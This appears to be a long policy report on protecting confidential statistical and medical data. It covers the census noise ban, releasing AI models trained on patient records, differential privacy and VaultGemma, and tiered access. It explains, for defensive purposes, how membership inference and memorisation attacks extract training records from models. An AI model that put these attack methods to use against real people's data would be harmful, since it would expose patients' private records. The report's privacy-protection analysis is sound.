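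Accounts of the Boston session differ on whether the bureau will drop whole products. Hart reports that leaders said they would discontinue none. But Talking Points Memo, using attendees' notes, reports that leaders confirmed entire datasets would disappear. Hart attended the session, so his account deserves more weight on what the leaders promised. Both could be partly right, though, because a product can keep its name and still lose many of its tables.

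#### The 2030 census

The order has also disrupted planning for the next census. The Census Bureau had begun a research programme on how to protect its data, but *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now carries a notice that the information is out of date. The bureau now plans to publish demonstration data in mid-2027, gather comments and make decisions in 2028.

The new demonstration should avoid one fault of the 2019 version, which users could compare only with tables that already contained swapped records. This time the bureau plans to provide a simulated version of the unprotected census file. Researchers will be able to apply different methods to it and measure how much each one reduces accuracy and how well it resists attack.

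Officials said in Boston that they would try to keep as much of the structure of the redistricting tables as confidentiality allows. But they cautioned that the bureau last published a redistricting file without noise in 1980. The 1980 file had less information on race, no separate count of voting-age people, and figures for individual blocks only in some areas. Jarosz and colleagues infer that users should expect less detail in 2030. Researchers may also find it harder to measure errors in the count. For example, they need each county's population by age to estimate how many young children the census missed.

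Leaked plans would go further and remove questions from the census. On 8 August *WIRED* reported, in a passage quoted by the DC Sociological Society, that the Commerce Department was circulating a draft rule to stop collecting data on racial minorities and LGBTQ+ people. The draft would also exclude undocumented immigrants from the count. Jarosz and colleagues write that the leaked documents present the ban on noise as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

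If the documents are genuine, they show that officials were using the order to justify a much larger change, but they do not prove that the department issued it for that purpose. The privacy argument for dropping the questions is also weak, because the bureau could collect the answers and publish them only for large areas. If it never asks, the information will not be available to anyone, even in a restricted data centre.

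A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, as NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out. But the bureau has to build and test its systems years in advance, and it has recently lost experienced staff. Permission to use noise again could therefore come too late for the bureau to use it well.

### What stewards of AI data would have to decide

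A public body that trains AI models on confidential records would face the same division of responsibility. For example, a health agency might want to publish a model that forecasts hospital demand. Its staff could measure how well the model works and how much an attacker could learn from it about individual patients, but they could not determine from those measurements alone how much risk patients should bear for better forecasts.

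Lawmakers would have to choose between regulating the result, by limiting how successful specified attacks on the model may be, and regulating the method, by requiring or forbidding a particular way of protecting it. Inspectors can more easily check compliance with a rule about methods, but such a rule can become outdated when researchers find a new attack or a better defence. It can also cover cases its drafters hardly considered. The Commerce Department's ban, for example, grew largely out of a dispute about the census, yet it also applies to business statistics.

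A rule that sets only a goal has to be precise, because an instruction to put accuracy first or keep patients safe would let an agency justify almost any decision. A better rule would set a limit on risk and say how staff must test for it, but let them choose and improve the method for staying within the limit. Officials would need to review the tests regularly, because a model that resists current attacks may be vulnerable to new ones.

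Officials should be able to overrule technical staff on how much performance to give up for privacy, since that is a question of values. They should have much less freedom to overrule a finding that a model reveals patients' records. The agency can later release a model it wrongly held back, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. It would therefore make sense to require both the chief statistician and a named official to approve a release, so that either can stop it.

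The agency should also publish what risk it accepted, who accepted it, which alternatives they considered and whether technical staff objected, so that outsiders can judge the decision. It may need to keep some details of successful attacks secret, just as the Census Bureau keeps the value of p in its p% rule secret. US law already directs the White House budget office to write a rule on public risk assessments for statistical data, and the office had scheduled a draft for August 2026.

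A health agency could also borrow the idea behind the 2027 demonstration data. It could train a trial model on artificial patient records, publish both the model and the records, and invite researchers to try to recover individual records from the model. They could check every guess against the artificial records without exposing any real patients. The agency would still have to test the model trained on real records, because real medical histories may contain unusual combinations that the artificial ones lack.

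## When the output is a trained AI model

A health agency that wants to release an AI model trained on patients' records must decide whether the model is more like a published table or more like the records themselves. Some models summarise their training data, and staff can check and release these as they would a table, but models that contain the data have to stay in the restricted data centre with the records.

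### From a regression to a language model

A regression with ten coefficients is similar to a table in that each coefficient usually combines the values of many people or firms. In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues class regression coefficients as "safe statistics", which a centre can usually release after a brief check. The exception is a regression that amounts to a table of averages for small groups, which they expect a trained checker to spot easily.

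A nearest-neighbour model is at the other extreme. To predict whether a patient will survive a hospital stay, the program finds the most similar patients in its training records and looks up what happened to them. It needs those records every time it runs, so the model file includes them, and anyone who receives the file also receives the data. Support vector machines, another common type, also keep some of their training records. Even a harmless type of model can carry data by accident. Ritchie and colleagues show a simple regression whose saved file still contained the four observations used to fit it.

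A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction for each final group, called a leaf. If an agency trained a tree to predict who in the village from the first section receives income support, one question might separate residents over 65 from the rest. The leaf for residents over 65 would contain one woman, so its prediction would reveal whether she receives income support. The agency can prevent this by setting a minimum number of people per leaf, much as it does for the cells of a table.

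A minimum leaf size does not deal with leaves in which everyone has the same outcome, like the 12 teachers who had all been treated for depression. A reviewer can consider one such group in context, but a large tree may have many, produced by tiny variations in the data. Ritchie and colleagues consider it unresolved whether any single one matters.

Each passage of text used to train a large language model slightly changes the model's weights, so the passage's influence is spread over billions of numbers and mixed with that of every other passage. Unlike a decision tree, the model has no leaves, and it doesn't keep a list of records. Most passages can't be recovered from the model, but it can reproduce some word for word.

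### Why a reviewer cannot read the weights

Disclosure review starts by counting the people behind each figure. Reviewers can't do this for a weight in a language model, because every training record may have affected it. There are also too many weights to review. A model with seven billion weights has 1.4 million times as many numbers as the 5,000 estimates at which a request goes to the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board.

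AI models are larger than statistical models because they are built for a different purpose. Statisticians usually want to know how things relate in general, and prefer a few coefficients they can interpret. AI developers want accurate predictions for individual cases and accept far more parameters to get them. With that many parameters, a model can closely fit an unusual person's data instead of leaving her as an exception to the pattern.

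A table also contains a fixed set of figures, all of which the reviewer can see, but people can ask a model any question, including ones nobody had thought of when the agency approved it. If the agency keeps the model on its own server, it can limit and record the questions. Anyone who has the weights can ask as many as they like and inspect the model's internal calculations. Security researchers call an attack that uses only the model's answers a black-box attack, and one that uses the weights a white-box attack.

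### Memorisation

A model has memorised a record if someone can recover that record from it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used the usual test for text. They took about a million samples from the training data of Google's Gemma language models, gave each model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a sample, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a match as exact if every token was right, and as approximate if up to 10% of the text differed. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, but newer versions did so less often.

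Models trained on medical histories need a subtler test for memorisation. If a model correctly continues a diabetic patient's record with a prescription for insulin, it may have memorised her record, or it may have learned what doctors usually prescribe. The same distinction applies to the smoker in the earlier example, whose higher risk anyone could infer without his record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests that separate harmful leakage about a patient from useful knowledge about a population.

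*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) takes this further for models that predict the next event in a patient's electronic health record. It examines how much of a patient's history an attacker must supply before the model fills in the rest, and whether a short extract is enough to make it reveal sensitive events. It also uses clinically independent controls to help tell recall from ordinary medical prediction. For instance, correctly guessing that a diabetic patient broke her wrist on a certain date would be much stronger evidence of recall than a correct guess about insulin.

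### Membership inference

An attacker may learn something important without recovering a record. If an agency trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who can show that a politician's record was in the training data learns that he has had cancer. Inferring from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular person's record is called membership inference.

The attacker enters what he already knows about the politician, such as age and some medical history, into the released model. A model is often more confident about examples it was trained on, so the attacker builds similar models from other data, without the politician's record, and compares their confidence with the released model's. If the released model is unusually confident, he concludes that the record was in its training data.

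This attack usually works badly against large language models. In 2025 a group led by Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind trained many reference models to make the attack as strong as possible. In realistic conditions, it still had less than a 70% chance of ranking a random training example above a random outside one, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, and most passages are used only a few times, so the result is less reassuring about a model trained repeatedly on the records of a few thousand patients.

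#### A few patients can carry most of the risk

An attack's average accuracy can also hide the people who are most exposed. Suppose an attacker tries to tell which of 10,000 people were in a model's training data, and half of them were. He is right about all 100 people with rare diseases, but does no better than a coin toss on the 9,900 with common illnesses. His overall accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless because it is barely better than guessing.

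According to the 2026 audit study, average measures may hide leakage of this kind. Tests should therefore report how many people an attacker can identify with very few false alarms, and examine those people separately. The Census Bureau faced the same problem with swapping in 2010.

### GRAIMATTER: planning for release from the start

British research centres have done the most detailed work on turning these tests into a procedure. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues reported in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (2023) that few centres supported training such models, partly because staff had no practical guidance on releasing them. The centres' existing rules covered statistical results and did not fit models well.

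Several of these researchers had tried to fill the gap in 2022 with a project called GRAIMATTER. They trained models, attacked them and tested tools for checking them, with advice from two public representatives on the team and five public workshops. The resulting guide, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), states that nobody can tell whether a model is safe just by looking at it. The guide covers a research project from start to finish, because it may be too late to make a model safe once it is finished.

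Before the project starts, the researchers and the centre discuss the risk of disclosure as part of the application. The committees that approve the application should include members of the public and see details of the risks and the planned controls. Researchers, staff and committee members take courses on trained models. Researchers also sign a declaration with additional clauses about these models.

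While the project is running, the centre provides tools for training models, and the researchers describe their input data in a standard format. The centre permanently withholds some relevant records from the researchers. Staff later use these records to test for membership inference, because they can only learn whether an attack works by comparing people who were in the training data with similar people who were not.

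Under the guide, models that store records, such as nearest-neighbour models, need additional controls, as do models with enough parameters to memorise records, such as deep learning models. Researchers could train these models on aggregated data or use differential privacy. The controls also apply to models trained on synthetic records, because the guide advises treating synthetic data as personal data.

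Before release, staff run a range of attacks on the model, and the body legally responsible for the data approves these checks. The centre stores a copy of the software that produced the model so that auditors can reproduce it. A public register should list the model, its release and its controls. If safety depends on limiting the questions users can ask, someone outside the centre should test those limits, and a contract should specify who maintains them.

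The guide says centres should charge for this additional work and consider outsourcing its most technical parts. It also warns that data protection law may apply to the finished model, so anyone who receives it may need a data-sharing agreement.

### SACRO-ML and a release from Dundee

The SACRO project, which built the checks on tables covered earlier, extended and simplified GRAIMATTER's software into a package called SACRO-ML. While a researcher trains a model, the package's "safe wrappers" around common types of model warn about risky settings, such as allowing very small leaves in a decision tree. Once the model is finished, SACRO-ML simulates attacks on it and writes a report for the reviewer.

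*Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, from the Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee, describes how HIC uses such tests. Researchers who plan to train a model may have to complete a triage form at the start and keep it up to date. When they ask to take the model out, staff check the data used to train it, the contracts and the researchers' understanding of the risks. The researchers also answer questions about the model, including its accuracy and file size. A large file can be a warning sign, since a model much bigger than its task requires has more room to store records.

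A technical expert then attacks the model with full access to its weights. The centre uses another, purpose-built AI model to estimate the risk that someone could recreate the source data. The centre bases its decision on the worst attack result and reserves the right to refuse release.

The centre also checks models that researchers bring in. Staff scan the files for malicious software and may ask for evidence that the model contains no embedded data. HIC treats moving a model between two projects inside the centre as a release followed by an import, because the second team may have no right to see the first team's data.

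### RELEASE-AI and what remains unsolved

In September 2025, several of the GRAIMATTER researchers presented a broader framework, RELEASE-AI. It divides a project into six phases (design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release) and assigns responsibility for the checks in each. Its main addition is a system of tiers. A centre places each project in a tier based on how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be, and adjusts the checks to match. A small model for use inside one hospital would need less scrutiny than one anybody could download.

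The framework also extends beyond release, with licences, secure systems that answer questions without sharing the weights, and continued monitoring. The framework is a sensible way to ration scarce experts. But a tier depends on a prediction about who will attack the model, and for a public model that prediction has to hold for as long as copies exist.

No standard sets an acceptable result for these attacks. A centre can cite a rule when it refuses a table with fewer than three firms in a cell. If an attack correctly identifies 8% of the patients in a model's training data with few false alarms, staff have no equivalent threshold to compare that result with. They also cannot test the model against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

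It is also unclear what counts as disclosure when a reconstruction is imperfect. Ritchie and colleagues include an image of a face that other researchers recovered from a model. The image differs from the original, but someone who knew the person might well recognise it. Similarly, a doctor might recognise a blurred scan of an unusual tumour.

Professional habits add to the difficulty, because a model can do well on computer scientists' tests and still worry a statistician. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attacker is right. Statistical agencies also worry about an attacker who wrongly believes he has identified someone, because that mistake may also make people stop trusting the agency.

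### life2vec: a model that stayed inside

life2vec is an early example of a generative-style model built within a statistical agency's own system. Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published it in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2023. They used registers held by Statistics Denmark, which cover about six million people and record events such as diagnoses, jobs, income and changes of address.

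The researchers treated each life as a text, with events in place of words. They trained the model first to learn how events tend to follow one another, and then to predict outcomes such as whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

They published their method and code but left the data and the trained model on Statistics Denmark's secure servers. They said that sharing the model more openly would require further research on protecting the people whose data trained it. Other scientists could therefore study the design but could not download the weights and test them for information about Danish residents. NHS England chose the same arrangement for Foresight.

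This avoided having to judge whether the weights were safe, but made the work harder to check. It also allowed impostors to set up websites that offered to calculate a visitor's date of death with life2vec, and the researchers had to warn the public that none of these sites had access to the model.

### The American rule for genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricts the sharing of all generative models trained on its controlled genomic collections, which hold people's genetic data and are open only to approved researchers. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued by NIH on 28 March 2025, classes these models, including their weights, as "data derivatives". The agreement that researchers sign already forbids them to share derivatives without NIH's approval.

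Researchers may still train a generative model if NIH has approved that use. They can share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete it when the project closes, so they have to renew the project to keep using it.

NIH described the halt on sharing as temporary. In May, it used its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) to ask how serious the risk of leakage was and which techniques could reduce it. It also promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share their models. The consultation closed on 16 July.

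NIH does not seem to have issued that guidance. It has published the responses, according to its list of *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but in August 2026 its policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed no new rule on sharing generative models. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), issued in April, still requires developers to destroy all data derivatives when they finish. The temporary pause therefore still appeared to be in force in August 2026, more than 16 months after it began.

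In a draft policy published in December, NIH (2025) proposed a wider reform that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including genomic data, health records and facial images. The draft does not mention generative models. Its most closely related proposal covers imputation servers, which use a reference collection of genomes to fill in missing parts of a user's genetic data.

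Approved users may not currently build such servers from controlled data. The draft would allow it if the server were protected against known attacks, kept in a secure setting, and run or funded by a federal agency. NIH was thus willing to consider letting people query a product of the data while the data stayed protected. The same approach might suit a generative model.

NIH accepted comments on the draft until 18 March 2026 and later released them as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In its response, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. Reproducibility matters under the current rule because others can't use a deleted model to check the researchers' results.

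NIH's rule is easy to apply and needs no attack tests. It is a reasonable precaution with genomic data, which people cannot change after a leak and partly share with their relatives. But the rule treats a well-protected model the same as one that reproduces its training data, so a researcher who takes more care gains no more freedom to share. It also singles out generative models, although a simple nearest-neighbour model can expose more. The general ban on distributing controlled data would have to cover that case.

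### The European test

European data protection authorities instead consider what information someone could extract from a particular model. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, set out this test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

The Board rejected the idea that a model is anonymous simply because it consists of numbers. A developer who claims anonymity has to show an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain such data, even by accident, by asking the model questions. Both assessments must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

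If the model passes, it does not count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. If it fails, anyone who holds the weights may need a legal basis for doing so. Regulators decide case by case, looking at how the developer chose the data, trained the model and tested it against attacks. They also consider who will have access, since an internal tool faces fewer attackers than a public one.

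Unlike NIH's rule, the European test can distinguish between models. A small regression on hospital demand would probably pass, while a model that completes patients' histories would need strong evidence. But the opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same attack report. The result can also change if someone finds a new attack after the developer has published the weights.

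### Training with differential privacy

To avoid relying only on known attacks, a developer can limit how much any single example affects the weights during training. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training in a few places.

1. The program picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example.
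3. It clips the gradients. If a gradient's overall length is above a limit C, the program shrinks it to C. With a limit of 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the total. The standard deviation of the noise is σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the batch size, B, and uses it to adjust the weights.
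6. It repeats these steps many times, while separate software adds up the privacy loss and keeps it within the budget.

The average change in each round is therefore

(1 ÷ B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C ÷ |gᵢ|) + noise]

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and |gᵢ| is its length. Clipping does the same job as capping incomes before adding noise to their total. Without it, one very unusual patient could move the weights so far that no reasonable amount of noise would hide her.

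Choosing batches at random also means each round uses less of the privacy budget, because an attacker does not know in which rounds, if any, the program used a given record. The budget covers the finished weights, so the guarantee holds however many times people query or inspect them. This removes the problem of unlimited later queries, which no reviewer can solve by looking at a model.

### VaultGemma

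Google has shown that the method works for a language model trained from scratch. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, which has one billion weights and is small by current standards. Google Research's *VaultGemma* called it the largest open model trained this way.

Sinha and colleagues used a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and trained for 100,000 rounds, with roughly 518,000 sequences of text in each. If the program drew evenly from the full training collection of 13 trillion tokens, a given sequence had about one chance in 25,000 of being in any one round and was used about four times in total. In a round that included the sequence, the noise was smaller than the most the sequence could contribute, so the protection depended heavily on the attacker not knowing which rounds included it.

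The resulting guarantee has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Apart from that δ, studying the model can change someone's odds that it was trained on a particular sequence by a factor of at most 7.4. The guarantee is much stricter than that of the 2020 census, which had an ε of 19.61, but the two protect different things.

#### What the guarantee covers

The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A long document fills many sequences, and the program could sample one document up to seven times and count each copy separately. If five sequences describe the same person, their combined limit is an ε of 10, which could turn a 50% belief into near certainty. A fact that appears on a thousand web pages has practically no protection.

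Protecting each sequence separately may be acceptable for web text, where a widely repeated fact is seldom secret. It would be a poor choice for medical records, because one patient's history can fill dozens of sequences. To protect each patient, a health agency would have to limit the combined influence of all their records. It would then need more noise or more patients to reach the same ε.

In the memorisation test described above, Sinha and colleagues found no exact or approximate matches from VaultGemma, although an ordinary model built with the same older training recipe did memorise text. This result agrees with the theory, but the test detects only copied wording, and a model could still reveal a fact about someone in different words.

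#### What it costs

The protection made the model much less capable. Sinha and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with a 2019 version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Test (percentage correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
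| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from other improvements in its newer design. Google Research also reports that the noise added in private training makes it less stable and requires much larger batches and more computing power. Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train this small model.

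### Rare facts and invented ones

The loss is greatest for knowledge that appears in few training examples, as the general knowledge scores suggest. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied what a privately trained model does when it has not learned a fact. They had models write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article.

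On scientific topics, the Wikipedia articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of those from the ordinary Gemma 3 model. GPT-2, which was released before the articles were written, scored 39.1%. VaultGemma had probably been trained on the articles but got almost no measurable benefit from them. It made false statements about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which makes a model less certain about the next word and more likely to pick a wrong one. In another experiment, they trained the older GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, not even those that appeared 60 times in each pass.

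That threshold may not hold for a large project, because the experiment used only 30 facts and private training works best with very large batches, where the noise is small compared with the total. But the direction of the result follows from how differential privacy works. It is meant to hide a fact recorded for only one patient, and a model cannot both hide that fact and reproduce it correctly.

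A model that forecasts how many beds each region will need loses little accuracy, because thousands of patients contribute to each pattern. The loss could be dangerous in a model that advises doctors on a disease with 40 known cases. In that case, the agency would do better to let researchers working with those doctors use the detailed records inside a restricted data centre.

#### Adding confidential data at the end

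Developers can limit the drawbacks of differential privacy by starting with a model trained on public text and using the technique only for the final training on confidential records, which is called private fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning on new Wikipedia articles about AI did not noticeably damage a model's existing knowledge but added little to it. The share of supported claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and did not improve at the stricter ε of 8, where it was 31.6%.

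Google's focus has shifted toward private fine-tuning. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 conference talk, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that the method works at scale, and demonstrated private fine-tuning for companies with their own data. The talk's description mentioned no larger successor. With private fine-tuning, the guarantee covers only the confidential data added at the end, and the model may still repeat personal information from the public text it was trained on earlier.

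The Commerce Department's ban on noise might prevent the Census Bureau from using either approach. Private training leaves the confidential records unchanged, but so did the 2020 census system, which the bureau now treats as forbidden. Unless the department decides otherwise, the bureau would probably have to protect a public model without private training, the only training method that limits what all later questions can reveal.

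## Ways to give controlled public access to data and models

An agency that cannot make a dataset or model safe for everyone may still be able to share a version of it with some people. Under tiered access, the agency offers several versions and sets stricter conditions for the more detailed ones. The 2018 law that revised CIPSEA requires a system of this kind for US statistical agencies. It directs the White House budget office to set standards for grading confidential datasets by sensitivity and matching each grade to a level of access.

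Suppose a public health insurer holds the diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays of 10 million people. A university wants to study why some patients return to hospital soon after going home. A software company wants to build an AI model that warns hospitals which patients are likely to return. The insurer could offer them six tiers of access.

| Tier | Who gets in | What staff check | Who is shut out |
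|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coarse tables | Anyone | Each table before publication | People who need individual records |
| 2. Synthetic records, with final runs on the real ones | Anyone with a feasible project | The user's program and its results | People who need details the synthetic file lacks |
| 3. Training inside a restricted data centre | Approved researchers | The project, the people, imported software and everything that leaves | People who cannot meet the conditions or pay for computing |
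| 4. A model that stays inside and answers questions | Registered users | The model, then how people use it | People who need to study or adapt the model |
| 5. Weights for approved users | Organisations under contract | The model and each recipient's security | Organisations that cannot meet the security terms |
| 6. Weights for everyone | Anyone | The model, once | Only people without a computer able to run it |

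The insurer can offer several tiers at once, and a model does not have to be in the same tier as the records it was trained on.

The first tier requires some staff time from the insurer and adds almost no expense per user. A table with 20 regions, 10 age bands and 50 groups of diagnoses has 10,000 cells. If each person appears in one cell, the average cell contains 1,000 people, but cells for rare diseases will be much smaller, and staff will have to merge or withhold them. Readers may still combine the table with others to learn about individuals. The university could use the table to see which diagnoses are common in each region, but the company could not train its model on it, because the table doesn't connect a patient's prescriptions to what happened to her next.

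### Writing code on synthetic records

For the second tier, the insurer's statisticians could build artificial patients one characteristic at a time. They might first draw an age and sex, then use a regression fitted to the real records to estimate the chance that someone of that age and sex has diabetes. They would use that chance to decide at random whether the artificial patient has diabetes. They would then draw prescriptions based on the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, and continue until the record was complete.

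The company can write and correct its program on these records without seeing a real one. The insurer then runs the finished program on the real records, a step agencies call validation, and reviews the results before returning them.

The Census Bureau has offered this service for more than a decade with the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which also covers benefits. Linking the answers to tax and Social Security records made the real file too revealing to publish, so the bureau released a synthetic version. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, last revised in July 2025, describes the application process. Applicants send a short description of their project and a list of the variables they need. The bureau checks only that the file contains those variables, and generally expects to approve an application within five business days, far less time than reviews for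 the restricted data centres take.

Users download four synthetic versions of the file, so they can see how much their results depend on the random draws. The bureau validates results for free, in as little as seven business days if the program runs without errors. It limits how many results each project can receive, and it strongly urges researchers not to publish anything it has not validated.

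The Commerce Department's ban on noise leaves it unclear whether the bureau could release a new version of this file, which would be both a tool for testing programs and a public product.

### How often synthetic results match real ones

*A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) compared results from the same analyses run on the synthetic survey file and the confidential one. For simple statistics, such as averages and medians, the typical (median) difference was 8%. For regressions it was 24%, although half of that came from one study of disability insurance. The paper also compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from 94 regression results in each file.

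| Conclusion from the synthetic file | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Same as from the real file | 59 |
| Missed a relationship in the real file | 31 |
| Found a relationship absent from the real file | 2 |
| Found the opposite relationship | 2 |

Analyses of the synthetic file rarely found relationships that were absent from the original data, but they often missed ones that were there. A researcher who finds no relationship in the synthetic file should therefore be slow to abandon her idea.

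Stanley and Totty's *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* attributes the pattern of failures to how the bureau made the file. Results were worst when researchers added outside data. If the university matched local air pollution to the insurer's synthetic patients, it would probably find no link with hospital stays, even if a strong one existed, because the statisticians had not used pollution to generate the records. The file also tracked changes in a person's earnings poorly, because the bureau had modelled each year's earnings instead of the change between years. A model that predicts a patient's return to hospital also depends on changes in one person over time.

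Both researchers work for the Census Bureau, and they tested one file made with a method from 2003. They regard their results as a minimum for what synthetic data can achieve, which is reasonable because newer methods are often more accurate. But designers must choose which relationships to preserve, whatever method they use.

There is less evidence on businesses, and it is older. In the preliminary report *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, Vilhuber and Abowd (2015) examined a synthetic version of the Longitudinal Business Database, the file the economist in the earlier section used to study highways and factories. For four validation requests, they measured how much the range of plausible values for each result in the synthetic data overlapped with the range in the original data. The average overlap was 87% for one request and between 10% and 22% for the other three.

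Only 5 of 79 projects had asked for validation, and three of the five wanted more results than the Disclosure Review Board would allow. The economist could not have used the file, because it did not include factory locations. Of 21 applicants the bureau turned down, 11 had wanted to study geography.

Vilhuber and Abowd also describe a case in which validation recovered a lost finding. The economist Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues were studying how couples divide their income. In several datasets, they saw the number of couples drop abruptly where the wife began to earn more than the husband. The synthetic survey file did not show this drop. It appeared when the bureau ran the same program on the real records, and the economists published it.

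An AI model trained only on synthetic patients would have the same weakness, since it could learn only the patterns that the insurer's statisticians had kept. The company can use the synthetic records to find errors in its code, but the final training run has to use the real ones. That run produces a model instead of a few figures, and the insurer has to decide where the company may take the model.

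### Replacing the staff who run the code

Validation takes a lot of work. At the Census Bureau, staff read each program, ran it and checked the output by hand. Programs often failed because a file was missing or the bureau had a different version of the software. An insurer with hundreds of users would need either many more staff or a way to automate the job.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has been developing an automatic validation server for tax records. *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype* (Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher would use it.

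1. She writes her program in the language R and tests it on synthetic tax records.
2. She submits it to the server, which runs it on the real records and shows her the results with random noise added.
3. If they are too inaccurate, she spends part of a limited privacy budget to see them with less noise.
4. When she is satisfied, she spends from a second budget to release the figures she wants to publish.

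The server also estimates the likely error at each setting, so the researcher can choose a setting before using any of her budget. She has separate budgets for exploration and publication, so exploring doesn't use up the budget she needs to publish, but she must keep the exploratory results inside the secure system.

According to Burman (2024), the noise depends on how strongly outliers affect a result, and the method relaxes differential privacy. The server sets the noise based on the records it holds, whereas strict differential privacy must cover every possible dataset. This usually means less noise, but the privacy guarantee is weaker because the amount of noise depends on the records and so reveals some information about them.

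In 2024 the prototype could handle tables and common regressions. Its developers still had to work out how to add outside data, how much noise complex analyses need and how to show users their programming errors. Showing errors is hard because a message can contain the real data value that caused the error. Tyagi gives a schedule, running to 2029, for testing and improving the third version.

The Commerce Department's ban should not affect this server, because the tax agency belongs to the Treasury. But the server would be of little use to the company, because a privacy budget designed for a few dozen coefficients cannot cover the millions of weights in an AI model unless the developer builds the privacy protection into the training.

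### Training inside and answering questions from outside

In the third tier, the company's engineers would train their model in a restricted data centre and could take out only reviewed results, such as its accuracy for different age groups. According to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register, even after the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) has approved a project, it requires a licence signed by a senior official at the researcher's organisation and a notarised promise not to disclose anything. It also asks for the computer's serial number and the screen's position. Every year, users confirm that they will use the data only for processing, statistical analysis and statistical reporting.

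NCSES expects to do this for about 20 newly approved applications a year. If hundreds of companies applied, the insurer would need a much larger office. It would also have to supply computing power. If the company needed 64 graphics processors for 30 days at $3 an hour each, one training run would cost about $138,000. A company might pay that readily, but many university groups could not, so charging the full cost would keep them from doing the research.

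Hospitals can't use a product that has to stay in the data centre, so in the fourth tier the insurer keeps the weights on its own server and lets hospitals send in a patient's details and receive her estimated risk. The insurer can round each answer to the nearest 10% to make membership inference harder, since the attack relies on small differences in the model's confidence. It can also limit the number of questions per account, keep a log, and block users who repeatedly submit the same patient's details with small changes.

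People can get around these limits by pooling their accounts, and anyone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop a large hospital with thousands of real patients. If 500 hospitals each asked 1,000 questions a day, the insurer would have more than 180 million entries a year in its log, and staff could examine only the few that software flagged. The insurer would also have to pay for the service for as long as hospitals relied on it.

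The fourth tier also creates a new confidentiality problem, because the hospital has to send its patients' details to someone else. Similarly, the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages developers to publish weights partly because many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the company running a closed model.

### Giving out the weights

If the insurer gives a hospital the weights, the hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' details elsewhere. In the fifth tier, the insurer would first attack the model to see what it reveals. It would then check each recipient's security and require a contract forbidding the recipient from copying the weights or trying to extract records from them. It could also put a slightly different hidden mark in each copy to trace leaks.

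The risk grows with the number of copies. Suppose each of 200 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A contract would at most let the insurer punish whoever leaked the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. The insurer should therefore hesitate to put a model in this tier if a public leak would be disastrous. The tier is better suited to a model that has passed its tests and that the insurer wants to keep from casual attackers.

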